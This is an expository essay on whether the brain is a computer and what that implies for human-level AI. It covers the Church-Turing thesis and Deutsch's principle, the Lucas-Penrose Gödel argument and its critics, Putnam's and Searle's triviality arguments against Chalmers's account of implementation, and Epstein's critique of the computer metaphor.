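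A hypothetical device called an accelerating Turing machine could compute the halting function. It takes half as long over each step as over the step before, so if its first step takes a minute, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether machine *n* stops, it writes "0" on a reserved square and then imitates machine *n*, changing the "0" to "1" if machine *n* stops. After two minutes the square holds the right answer. Nobody expects to build such a device, since its parts would soon have to move faster than light. But it follows exact rules throughout, so following rules does not by itself make a process computable. Whether nature contains processes like this is a question for physics.

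Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, explains that people commit what Copeland named the "Church–Turing fallacy" when they suppose that, if the brain is a mechanism, the Church–Turing thesis implies that the mind computes or that a Turing machine can simulate it. The thesis covers only calculation by rote, so it applies to the brain's activity only if that activity is computation of the same kind.

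Enthusiasts for AI are not the only ones to make the mistake. John Searle, one of AI's best-known critics, wrote in 1992 that a digital computer could "demonstrably" simulate the brain's operations, and that this followed trivially from Church's thesis. A sound version of the argument needs a second premise:

- A Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by rule.
- Mental processes are computations of that kind.
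- Therefore a Turing machine can carry out mental processes.

The second premise, that mental processes are computational, is the controversial one, and the Church–Turing thesis does not support it. It is also easily omitted. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini recalls including it in his draft of the article on artificial intelligence for a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science. The premise was lost in editing, so the article printed under his name committed the fallacy.

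A stronger thesis would fill the gap. Piccinini considers the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a physical system generates, by computation or in any other way, which would include those generated by brains. He calls this a Pyrrhic victory for computationalists. The claim is false as it stands because some physical processes are random, and even a corrected version would apply to every physical object, so it could not show that computation explains thinking. This is no problem for Chalmers, who needs only a simulation of the brain.

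### Deutsch's principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system. Such systems include any object that people could experiment on.

A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the two indistinguishable from outside, so that every possible experiment gives the same results with the same probabilities. A computer works by finite means if its steps never become shorter than some minimum, only a finite part of it moves in each step, that motion depends only on a finite part, and a finite rule describes the motion. The accelerating Turing machine violates the condition on step length.

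Turing had written about functions that people "would naturally" regard as computable. Deutsch replaced them with functions that a real physical system could compute, which turned a thesis about human calculation into a claim about nature. In his view, calculators can add because the laws of physics happen to permit a physical model of addition. Under other laws, addition might have been impossible to compute, and it is logically possible that some device could compute the halting function.

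Deutsch needed a new kind of computer because a Turing machine does not satisfy his principle in classical physics. A pendulum can start from any angle within a range, and there are more such angles than finite inputs on a tape, so a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a pendulum. Deutsch also wanted a computer that obeyed quantum theory, because classical physics is false.

Deutsch described a universal quantum computer. Each of its memory elements has two distinguishable values, like an ordinary bit, but can also be in a weighted combination of the two, with continuously variable weights. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, this machine could perfectly simulate every real finite system. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) restates the principle for general readers, saying that a universal computer should be able to simulate any physical process. A reader could easily take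 that to be about laptops, but Deutsch denied that the principle holds for them.

Quantum computers can compute only those functions on the whole numbers that a Turing machine can, although they perform some tasks faster. If the brain relied on familiar quantum effects, an ordinary computer might be too slow to simulate it, but everything the brain did would still be computable.

Deutsch compared the status of his principle to that of the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check them all to show that none simulates a suspected counterexample. But a well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would refute it indirectly. The principle is therefore a conjecture, and Deutsch's critics Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also call it one in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Their main objection is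 that nobody can obtain the equations and starting values for a brain.

Chalmers can rely on a weaker thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, if not perfectly. Copeland treats this too as an open question in the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that waves obeying a standard equation of physics can start in a computable state and develop in a way that no Turing machine can even approximate. Nobody knows whether the starting states they used can occur in nature. Other theorists have designed computers that would use the effect of gravity on time to decide whether any given program stops.

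There is some evidence that a Turing machine can compute what brains do. The logician Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behavior of any deterministic mechanism made of discrete parts, given a minimum size for the parts and a maximum speed for signals. Critics have since found exceptions, and Gandy himself excluded continuous systems, so his argument does not settle the question for the brain, where voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly. Piccinini argues more simply that neural mechanisms occupy a small region of space, and that there is little reason to think they can use the exotic conditions required by proposed machines that would compute more than a Turing machine can.

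A program may be able to simulate a system even if no program can answer every question about it. For some idealized quantum materials, no program can determine in every case whether there is a gap between the lowest energy level and the next one. This doesn't show that the materials can't be simulated, because a similar limit applies to Turing machines. A laptop can imitate any Turing machine step by step, although no program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop. Likewise, there may be questions about what a brain would eventually do that no program can answer, even if a program could simulate the brain from moment to moment.

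### What approximate simulation takes

Most equations that describe physical systems have no exact solution in the form of a formula. Scientists therefore approximate. They divide time into short steps and use the equations to calculate each state from the one before. Suppose that a disturbance in a nerve cell's voltage dies away at a rate of 10 percent of its current size per millisecond. This case is simple enough to solve exactly, and 36.79 percent of the disturbance remains after 10 milliseconds. A computer that takes steps gets these answers:

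| Length of step | Number of steps | Calculated remainder | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10 | 34.87% | 1.92 |
| 0.1 millisecond | 100 | 36.60% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 millisecond | 1,000 | 36.77% | 0.02 |

Ten times as much computation cuts the error to about a tenth, so the voltage's continuous variation is no obstacle in this example. But the method needs the right equation, a measurement of the starting voltage and a guarantee that the errors shrink as the steps get shorter. Piccinini notes that, for particular sets of equations, mathematicians have to find suitable methods and prove limits on their errors.

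Chaotic systems are harder to predict because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that an error in a simulated brain doubles every 10 milliseconds. In one second, 100 doublings multiply it by about 10³⁰. To predict the brain's exact state one second ahead, researchers would have to measure its present state to about one part in 10³⁰. An instrument ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 33 milliseconds. The system is still computable, since a program with more accurate starting values could predict further ahead, but nobody could measure those values accurately enough.

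That would rule out predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but human-level AI does not require such a prediction. A weather model cannot forecast rain on a given day two months ahead, but it can produce realistic weather, with storms of the right size and frequency. Similarly, a simulated brain could diverge from the original within a second and still behave like an intelligent person. People think sensibly even though their brains are noisy, which suggests that intelligence does not depend on every microscopic detail, though it does not show which details a simulation can leave out.

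Randomness prevents exact simulation in another way. If pure chance determines whether a nerve cell releases a chemical, no program is guaranteed to give the same result, because a program without a source of chance always gives the same output for the same input. But a program with a source of random numbers can release the simulated chemical with the same probability, which is all that Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation requires. A simulation can therefore choose a different word from the person and still be correct, provided the person could just as well have chosen that word.

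Approximation is therefore enough for human-level AI if a computer can approximate the equations that describe the brain. Lucas and Penrose argued that human thought shows computers cannot approximate all of them.

### The Gödel argument

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check any proof. A machine can also list the system's theorems one after another, so every formal system corresponds to a Turing machine. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

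Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic has some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. B. Rosser later removed the extra assumption.) Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which let him write, for any such system F, an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, G would be false, and F could also prove G's negation by checking the proof, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

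J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, used the first theorem against the view that the mind is a machine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can establish exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can. Its results are the theorems of a formal system F.
2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its statement G.
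4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

F could be any system, so Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He did not deny that machines can prove theorems, even new ones, so the success of recent AI systems in mathematics does not refute him.

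Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) using programs that never stop. He supposes that a program, A, contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a program runs forever. Given numbers *q* and *n*, A stops only if it has established that program number *q* runs forever on input *n*. He also assumes that A is sound, meaning that it never wrongly concludes that a program runs forever.

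1. Give A the same number twice. If A(*n*, *n*) stops, program *n* runs forever on the input *n*.
2. The instruction "apply A to *n* and *n*" is itself a program with one input, so it has a number. Call it *k*.
3. Let *n* be *k*. If A(*k*, *k*) stops, program *k* runs forever on the input *k*.
4. But program *k* running on the input *k* is the same computation as A(*k*, *k*). If it stopped, it would run forever, which is impossible. So it never stops.
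5. Program *k* therefore runs forever on the input *k*, and A cannot establish this. But anyone who knows that A is sound has just established it.

Penrose first concluded only that mathematicians do not find truths by using a program they could know to be sound. He then argued that it was implausible for them to use an unsound program, or a sound one they could never recognize as sound. He therefore believed that the brain does something no program can do. Since the known laws of physics seemed to him computable, he looked for the missing process in a future theory that would unite quantum mechanics with gravity.

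### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Both versions require the mathematician to know that her own reasoning is reliable. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F, which is supposed to contain all her ability in arithmetic, is consistent. Penrose's last step likewise works only for someone who knows that A is sound.

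Hilary Putnam made this objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), a year before Lucas's paper appeared. He asked us to suppose that a person is a Turing machine. The person can prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, but the machine can prove that too. The machine cannot prove that it is consistent, and the person probably can't either if the machine's program is very complicated, so the comparison shows no difference between them.

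People can be sure that their beliefs are consistent and still be wrong. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied to such worries that human inconsistencies are more like occasional mistakes, because people who notice a contradiction give up one of the beliefs that led to it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything.

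The reply is reasonable as a description of people, but a machine can also revise its answers. A program can answer "runs forever" whenever it is asked whether another program stops, then simulate the other program and change its answer if that program stops. The accelerating machine used the same procedure, but this program runs at ordinary speed. It ends up with the right answer to every such question, though nobody can tell in general when its answer has become final. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove once and for all, but it does not prevent a machine from making mistakes and correcting them, as Lucas says human mathematicians do.

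Turing considered the objection from Gödel's theorem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that every digital computer must fail on some question, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect was free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them, because another machine can answer the question the first one missed.

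In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman found several technical errors in the logic of Penrose's version, but he did not think they were why the argument failed. His deeper objection was that a formal system is a poor model of how mathematicians work, because they find proofs through trial and error, analogy and insight, not by listing the consequences of fixed axioms. Feferman thought it extremely implausible that the mind is computational, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

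Peter Koellner (2018) made the dispute precise in a two-part article, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized*. He started from a more cautious claim that Gödel made in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems no human mind could ever solve. Koellner wrote down formal principles for what an idealized mathematician can know and showed that Gödel's claim follows from them. But the principles neither prove nor refute either half of the claim on its own.

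Earlier results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson help to explain why. Under principles of this kind, the idealized mathematician cannot know of any particular machine that it produces exactly the truths she can know, but she can know without contradiction that some machine does. Lucas's argument works against a mechanist who gives him a program and claims they can both know that it matches Lucas, but not against one who claims only that such a program exists. Koellner also examined a subtler argument from *Shadows of the Mind*, which begins with a mathematician supposing that she is the system F, and concluded that it fails too.

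These replies show that Gödel's theorem does not prove the mind is non-computational, but they do not show that the mind is computational. It would be circular to reply to Penrose that brains are physical and that computers can simulate everything physical, because his argument, if sound, would refute the second claim.

### The price of a non-computational machine

Chalmers replied to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an artificial system need not be a computer. How much he concedes by saying this depends on which of them is right.

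According to Chalmers, Dreyfus denies that the brain manipulates symbols according to rules but allows that it may work like a neural network. A digital computer can run a neural network, so someone who expects human-level AI from ordinary computers can accept Dreyfus's objection without giving up that expectation.

If Penrose is right that intelligence needs a process no program can even approximate, a larger neural network on faster chips will still lack it, because multiplying signals by weights and adding them up is computation. Engineers would have to discover the process, learn to control it and build a new kind of hardware around it. Penrose's own candidate depends on a physical theory that does not exist yet. Chalmers cites past progress in computer simulation as evidence that people will be able to emulate the brain, but that progress would not be evidence that they could build a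 machine that uses this process.

The reply is safer if living nerve cells count as hardware, because tissue made of the brain's own material would presumably have whatever special physics the brain has. But people have always produced new brains by having children, so the claim that intelligent tissue is possible is hardly a prediction about technology. It doesn't help a reader judge whether a data center will contain a human-level intelligence.

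### With and without the physical thesis

If a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, then some program would behave much as a human being does. That would answer Sutskever's question of why a digital computer should not do what the brain does, since in principle it could. This thesis rules out Penrose's view, but it sets no limit on the program's size or running time and gives no method for finding out what to put in it.

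If the thesis is false, the consequences depend on where it fails:

| Where the thesis fails | Consequence for ordinary computers |
|---|---|
| Only in exotic systems, such as computers near black holes | None, since the brain is not such a system |
| In the brain, but in a process that intelligence does not need | An exact copy of the brain's physics is impossible, but a different program may reach the human level |
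| In a process that intelligence needs | No simulation of the brain's physics will do, and human-level AI probably needs new hardware |

Only the last case would rule out human-level AI on ordinary computers, and even there the word "uncomputable" can mislead, because a person lives for a limited time and presumably can distinguish only finitely many stimuli and make finitely many distinguishable responses. In principle, a lookup table, which stores an output for every possible input, could therefore list her response, or the probability of each response, to every possible history of stimuli. Some program contains that table, whatever physics her brain uses. But the table would be too large to build. Even if she received just one of two stimuli each second, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible histories after five minutes, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

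A program that looks up the brain's responses in a table exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody could fill in the table or store it. A program that follows the brain's physics would be far smaller, because it would calculate each response when needed. The physical thesis adds the possibility of this smaller program to the argument from the brain, and Penrose's view would rule it out. So far nobody has found a process in the brain that a computer cannot approximate, and the Gödel argument does not show that there must be one. It is therefore reasonable to grant the thesis for brains as a well-supported hypothesis, though it does not follow from anything Turing proved.

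## What it means to say that the brain computes

Critics have posed a dilemma for claims like Sutskever's that the brain is a computer. If an object computes whenever it can be described in computer terms, then everything computes, and calling the brain a computer is uninformative. If computing requires more than that, someone has to show that the brain meets the extra conditions.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, complained that writers on the mind often conflate whether the brain is a physical mechanism with whether it is a digital computer. This makes anyone who doubts that the brain computes seem to believe in immortal souls. Chalmers's broad sense of "machine" separates the two questions.

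### Putnam's rock

Computer scientists have an exact theory of programs, but it does not cover which physical objects run them. Philosophers use "implementation" for the relation between a computation and the object that carries it out. Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest accounts of implementation in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "simple mapping account". It requires only that someone can pair the object's physical states with the program's states so that the changes match. If the program goes from A to B, an object in a state paired with A must next go into a state paired with B. *Computation in Context* (2024) says the account works for many kinds of computation, though most philosophers now find it far too permissive.

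Putnam exposed the weakness himself, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a table that determines which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction in detail. Suppose that a rock passes through the physical states s1, s2, s3 and s4 in four minutes. The states are all different, because light and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly. Anyone may now give these states names:

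| Minute | Physical state | Names for an alternating program | Names for a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | 3 |
| 2 | s2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | s3 | A | 1 |
| 4 | s4 | B | 0 |

Suppose a rock passes through four states, s1, s2, s3 and s4, in four minutes. If "A" means "s1 or s3" and "B" means "s2 or s4", the rock has run the program A, B, A, B. If the four states are instead named 3, 2, 1 and 0, the rock has counted down from 3 to 0. The method works for any program that takes no input, because anyone who knows what the program does at each step can name the rock's states to match. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, then the rock has a mind.

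Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s1 or s3" is not a real state of the rock, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule it out. Ordinary computers also treat different physical states as the same state. A memory cell holds a 1 at any voltage within a certain range, and countless arrangements of electrons produce each voltage.

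### Searle's wall

Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought the trouble came from how people define computers. Engineers define a carburetor by its physical effect, so only some materials can be used to make one. They define a computer by its 0s and 1s, and anything can serve as a 0 or a 1 if someone treats it as one. Ned Block had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had imagined a flock of pigeons that worked as a Turing machine by pecking. Defenders of computationalism enjoyed such examples, but Searle thought they should have worried. He argued that being a 0 or a 1 depends on an observer, unlike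 a physical feature such as mass.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that walls run WordStar. He did not think this would help, because an observer would still have to treat something as a symbol. A full reply must therefore show that most objects fail to run most programs, and that this failure does not depend on the observer.

### What would have happened otherwise

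Chalmers objects that Putnam's names describe only what the rock did, while a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun. If we name its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to run a program that alternates between 0 and 1. But in the evening, the same rock at the same temperature would cool down. The sun caused the sequence, and being at one temperature doesn't reliably lead to the next.

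Chalmers shows that this objection is not enough by itself by repairing Putnam's argument. Suppose that the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that passes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it, such as a scratch on the surface. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial accounts for states that never came up. If the program also has states C and D that alternate, the first dial position can stand for the run that starts with A and another position for the run that starts with C. Had the dial been in that other position, the rock would have gone from C to D. Every object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

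Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. What a person does next depends on what she sees and hears. A wind-up toy might go through a sequence of states that matched hers, but it would have gone through the same sequence whatever anyone said to it.

A push-button lamp shows what inputs add. Each press turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. Suppose that someone presses the button every minute, so that the lamp goes off, on, off, on, and that a clocklike rock has states named to match:

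| Current state and input | Lamp's next state | Rock's next state |
|---|---|---|
| Off, press | On | On |
| Off, no press | Off | On |
| On, press | Off | Off |
| On, no press | On | Off |

The rock fails in both cases where nobody presses, because it changes state anyway. Putnam agreed that an arbitrary object does not implement an automaton with inputs and outputs. He claimed instead that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them, whatever happens inside the object.

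That would still be a problem for anyone who cares about inner workings. Chalmers compares a device that answers 0 to every number with one that tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 anyway, so the two behave identically. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it formally implements the prime tester. Each new input produces a record that has never occurred before, so one can label each record with the state the prime tester would have reached.

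To rule this out, Chalmers requires independent parts. He describes the state of a computation as a list of values, one for each component, and calls such a machine a combinatorial state automaton. An object implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the object, and only if the regions change as the computation specifies for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. A hundred on-off components have about 10³⁰ combinations. If a rock were divided into a hundred regions, one might find names for the regions' states that fit the few combinations it went through. But the name of a region's state has to stay the same whatever the other regions are doing, so renaming the states cannot make all the remaining combinations fit.

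This also gives Chalmers a reply to Searle. An observer may choose among many correct descriptions of an object, such as a laptop running several programs at once. But whether a description is correct depends on what causes what in the object, and the wall almost certainly lacks the causes and effects that WordStar requires. Searle can still say that nothing in a laptop is a symbol until someone reads it as one. That matters if the question is what the symbols mean, but the laptop would respond to keystrokes the same way even if everyone forgot what the symbols meant.

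### Gaps in the causal account

Chalmers found two faults in his own definition. One is that it counts some systems as running programs they don't really run. If every component records the complete previous state of all the components, one can again label the records to fit any program. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No real object could do this for long, but Chalmers thought a good definition should still exclude it, and he left open what further condition would do so.

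The definition is also too strict because it requires a fixed region for each component, while ordinary computers move data around in memory and keep track of the new address. Chalmers suggested that a looser kind of independence might be enough but did not say how loose it could be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the question of where a computing system ends. The factory that made a chip is among the causes of what the chip does, but nobody wants to include it in the computation.

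In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) argues against appealing to what would have happened under other conditions. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the trace (the sequence of states that actually occurs) of an automaton running a program. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related worry about consciousness. Blocking an unused connection would leave every actual event in the system unchanged, so it would be odd if the system's experience vanished.

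Both arguments have some force against the view that running a program produces consciousness. They have much less force where intelligence is a matter of behavior and dispositions to behave, as in Chalmers's argument for human-level AI. A student who recites memorized answers to last year's exam can match a good student's answers, but an examiner can tell the two apart by asking different questions.

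### Where the work goes

Triviality arguments also fail a practical test. In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, Miłkowski asks why anyone would buy a new computer if they could ascribe new software to the old one. To write a letter on Searle's wall, a person would need a word processor to work out which movements of molecules stood for which text.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with whole numbers. By Putnam's method, the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on implements any Turing machine if we pair each number with the corresponding step of the machine. The post points out that such a pairing only lists the steps, and all the computing went into making the list. With a real computer, the user needs only a short, fixed rule for reading the screen, and the machine does the computing.

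In 2024, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini turned a related idea into a condition for implementing a computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require an object's exact physical state to give just as much information about the course of the computation as the program state it stands for, and no more. In Putnam's example, s1 and s3 both count as A. The rock fails the condition because someone who knows it is in s3 also knows that the program is at its third step, which they couldn't tell from "A" alone. This condition is stricter than Chalmers's, under which every object implements some computation, even if only a trivial one with a single state.

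### Meaning and function

Some philosophers add that a computing system must manipulate representations, which are states that stand for something. This excludes rocks if rocks represent nothing. But as Colombo notes, a brain without neural representations could not compute on this view either, and whether the brain has them is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if programs have meaning only because observers give it to them, an observer could just as easily give meaning to a wall. Some simple computing devices also seem to represent nothing, such as an AND gate, a circuit that outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.

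Piccinini's mechanistic account instead requires that an object have the function of computing. Rocks have no function, so they do not compute. The account also allows for errors. If a calculator with a damaged chip adds 3 and 3 and gets 7, that is a mistake because the calculator's function is to add. Nothing the rock did could have been a mistake, because its states were named afterward. Colombo suggests that errors in neural computing might explain some mental dysfunctions, an idea that would make no sense if any activity could count as correct.

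Appealing to functions partly answers Searle's complaint, because he had asked for a fact about brains like the fact that hearts pump blood. But many parts of living things have functions. In the comments on Piccinini's blog post *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Eric Thomson asked whether simple enzymes would count as computing under the definition, and Piccinini called this a great point. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley criticizes another part of the account, the requirement that a computation not depend on the material that carries it out.

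The brain's functions surely include controlling the body. To show that it does this by computing in Piccinini's sense, neuroscientists would have to find that it follows rules that another material could follow just as well. This biological claim could turn out to be false of some or all of the brain.

### The latest machine

Scientists have had their own version of this dispute. Many critics begin with the history of comparing the brain to machines. Searle recalled people telling him in childhood that the brain was a telephone switchboard. He added that the neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington had compared it to a telegraph system, Freud to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and Leibniz to a mill. The zoologist Matthew Cobb gives a longer history in *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), in which scientists liken the brain to hydraulic machines and clockwork, later to telegraphs and telephone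 exchanges, and finally to computers.

The fact that people stopped comparing the brain to a mill is weaker evidence than it seems that they will stop comparing it to a computer. Some of the older comparisons were partly right, since nerves do carry electrical signals over a distance, as telegraph wires do. Computers also differ from mills and switchboards because, with the right program, they can imitate either. But people have always found it natural to liken the brain to the most impressive machine of their time, so the fact that the computer comparison seems natural now is no evidence that it is true.

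Miłkowski separates metaphors from models because researchers can test and reject a model but not a metaphor. For example, psychologists can test a computational model of mental arithmetic against the time people take and the errors they make. He therefore defends the literal claim that cognition involves computation, not the metaphor.

### Epstein's syllogism and the fly ball

The psychologist Robert Epstein brought the dispute to a wide audience in "The Empty Brain", a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon. He blamed the popularity of the computer comparison on a faulty syllogism:

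- All computers are capable of behaving intelligently.
- All computers are information processors.
- Therefore everything capable of behaving intelligently is an information processor.

Epstein is right that the argument's form is invalid. All sparrows can fly and all sparrows have feathers, but it doesn't follow that everything that can fly has feathers, since bats fly without them. An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, though, and computationalists can support theirs with models that fit the data.

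Epstein's best-known example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. On the view he opposed, the player's brain estimates the force and angle of the hit, calculates the ball's path and sends the player to where it will land. Epstein cited research from the 1990s by Michael McBeath and colleagues, who found that the player simply keeps running so that the ball's apparent motion against the background stays regular. Epstein concluded that catching a ball involves no computation.

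A simplified case, which the physicist Seville Chapman worked out in 1968, shows why the trick succeeds. Suppose that a ball comes straight toward the player with a constant horizontal speed *v*, that air resistance is negligible, and that the ball stays in the air for a time *T*. Let *g* be the acceleration due to gravity. At time *t*, the ball's height is (*g*/2) × *t* × (*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v* × (*T* − *t*). For a player who is standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the height divided by the distance:

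*g* × *t* / (2 × *v*)

For a player standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows at a steady rate. For example, if *g* is rounded to 10 meters per second squared and the ball travels horizontally at 20 meters per second for four seconds, the tangent is 0.25 after one second, 0.50 after two and 0.75 after three. If the growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the player and he should back up. If it slows, he should run in. He can do this without estimating the ball's speed or knowing the strength of gravity.

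Epstein was right that players need not calculate the path. But "back up if the growth speeds up, run in if it slows" is a rule for turning a measurement into a movement, and an engineer could build a robot that used it. The player measures and corrects his course, whereas a planet follows its orbit without measuring anything. If such a rule counts as computation, the example shows that the brain computes something simpler than people had supposed. If it does not, Epstein needs to give a definition of computation that excludes it.

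Epstein also described how poorly people draw a dollar bill from memory, and concluded that the brain stores no image of it. Miłkowski replies that computers do not always store things in full detail either. A JPEG file, for example, saves space by discarding some of the information in a photograph. This is a fair reply to the assumption that computer memory must be photographic, but it does not show that people store anything like a compressed file.

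Miłkowski is less convincing when he answers psychologists who say that people pick up information from the environment without processing it. He replies that a minimal kind of information processing occurs whenever one thing that can vary causes changes in another, and he admits that all physical causation then counts. People certainly process information in that sense, but so does any physical object that is affected by its surroundings, such as a rock. To say something specific about the brain, a computationalist needs evidence that it meets one of the stricter definitions.

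### Codes and definitions

Neuroscientists often support such claims by recording from a neuron, finding that its firing rate varies with the stimulus an animal sees, and reporting that the neuron "encodes" that stimulus. Romain Brette criticized this practice in a 2019 article on coding as a metaphor for the brain. The experimenter has a table that pairs firing rates with stimuli, but the rest of the brain receives only the firing. The table may also change with the circumstances. For example, if a hypothetical neuron fires 20 times a second for both a dim red light and a bright green one, the next neuron cannot distinguish the two lights by that rate alone.

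Brette's criticism partly resembles the case against Putnam. A table of correlations labels neural states, but a computation also needs the right transitions between them. Experimenters can get evidence of those transitions by intervening. If they stimulate the neuron and the animal then behaves as if it had seen the light, they have learned that the firing affects what happens next, which a correlation alone does not show.

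Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on both neuroscience and AI, argued in a 2022 article that the debate about the computer metaphor is a matter of semantics. In computer science, they say, a computer is any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function, and the brain is literally a computer in that sense. Outside computer science, people usually mean a manufactured device that processes its inputs one after another, and brains are not much like that. They recommend that researchers say which definition they are using and stop debating the metaphor.

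This explains why many people in this debate misunderstand each other, but the computer scientists' definition supports less than it seems to. A person with enough paper and patience can follow the table of any Turing machine, so she counts as a computer under that definition. But this doesn't show that her brain recognizes a face, catches a ball or remembers a voice in the same way.

Some objections depend on too narrow an idea of computers. Brette asked what the brain's program is and who writes it. Miłkowski answers that some computing devices, such as a single AND gate, have no program to load. Computers also don't have to be digital. The Perceptron, an early neural network, was analog. Miłkowski finds only one of the objections he surveys plausible at first glance, which is that common sense may be impossible or extremely hard to put into a machine. He concludes that there is no good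 reason to think that the brain is not a computer. This does not establish that it is one, and he leaves the positive case to longer works.

A more modest view is that computational models simplify the brain. In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Sprevak discusses the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's version of this view, which is that such models are one particularly helpful way to reduce the complexity of brain function. If Chirimuuta is right, a successful model shows that neuroscientists can ignore certain details for a certain purpose. An engineer who wants to reproduce everything a person can do has a different purpose and may need those details.

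In June 2026, Colombo described computationalism as both the main paradigm in cognitive science and one of its most contentious ideas. He presented it as a cluster of positions that differ on what kind of computation explains the mind and how to tell whether a physical system computes. The triviality arguments have recently received sustained attention, and the semantic and mechanistic accounts are rival answers to them.

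He says that support for computationalism comes partly from its usefulness in psychology and neuroscience, and partly from the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language. Arguments from the brain to human-level AI should use the evidence from artificial systems carefully, because if the main reason to believe that the brain computes is that computers have become good at human tasks, the brain adds no independent reason to expect computers to get better at those tasks.

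### Which computation

Even if the brain computes in a sense that excludes rocks and walls, an engineer who wants to build human-level AI by copying it still has to find out what it computes. Knowing the type of machine leaves many possibilities, even when the machine is tiny. An automaton with ten states and two possible inputs has 20 combinations of state and input, and any of the ten states could follow each one, so there are 10²⁰ possible transition tables. Many differ only in the names of the states, but at least 27 trillion remain when those are counted as the same.

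There may be no single table that describes the brain's computation. Chalmers expects the brain to implement many different automata, depending on which part one looks at and in how much detail. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even the stricter theories of implementation allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. It is also uncertain which processes belong to the computation. Colombo mentions that some processes that seem only to supply brain cells with energy may also play a computational role. If they do, a model that treats them only as energy supply would leave out part of the computation.

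An engineer does not need the brain's own program if another one behaves as intelligently, but the claim that the brain computes does not identify either program or provide a method of finding one. Someone who learns that a sealed box contains a computer knows that there is a program inside, but not what it is or whether she could work it out by watching the box. Chalmers called his account of implementation the easy half of the story. The harder half is to show that the properties a computation captures are the ones that give rise to a mind, and he allowed that the relevant organization might be continuous or even non-computable.

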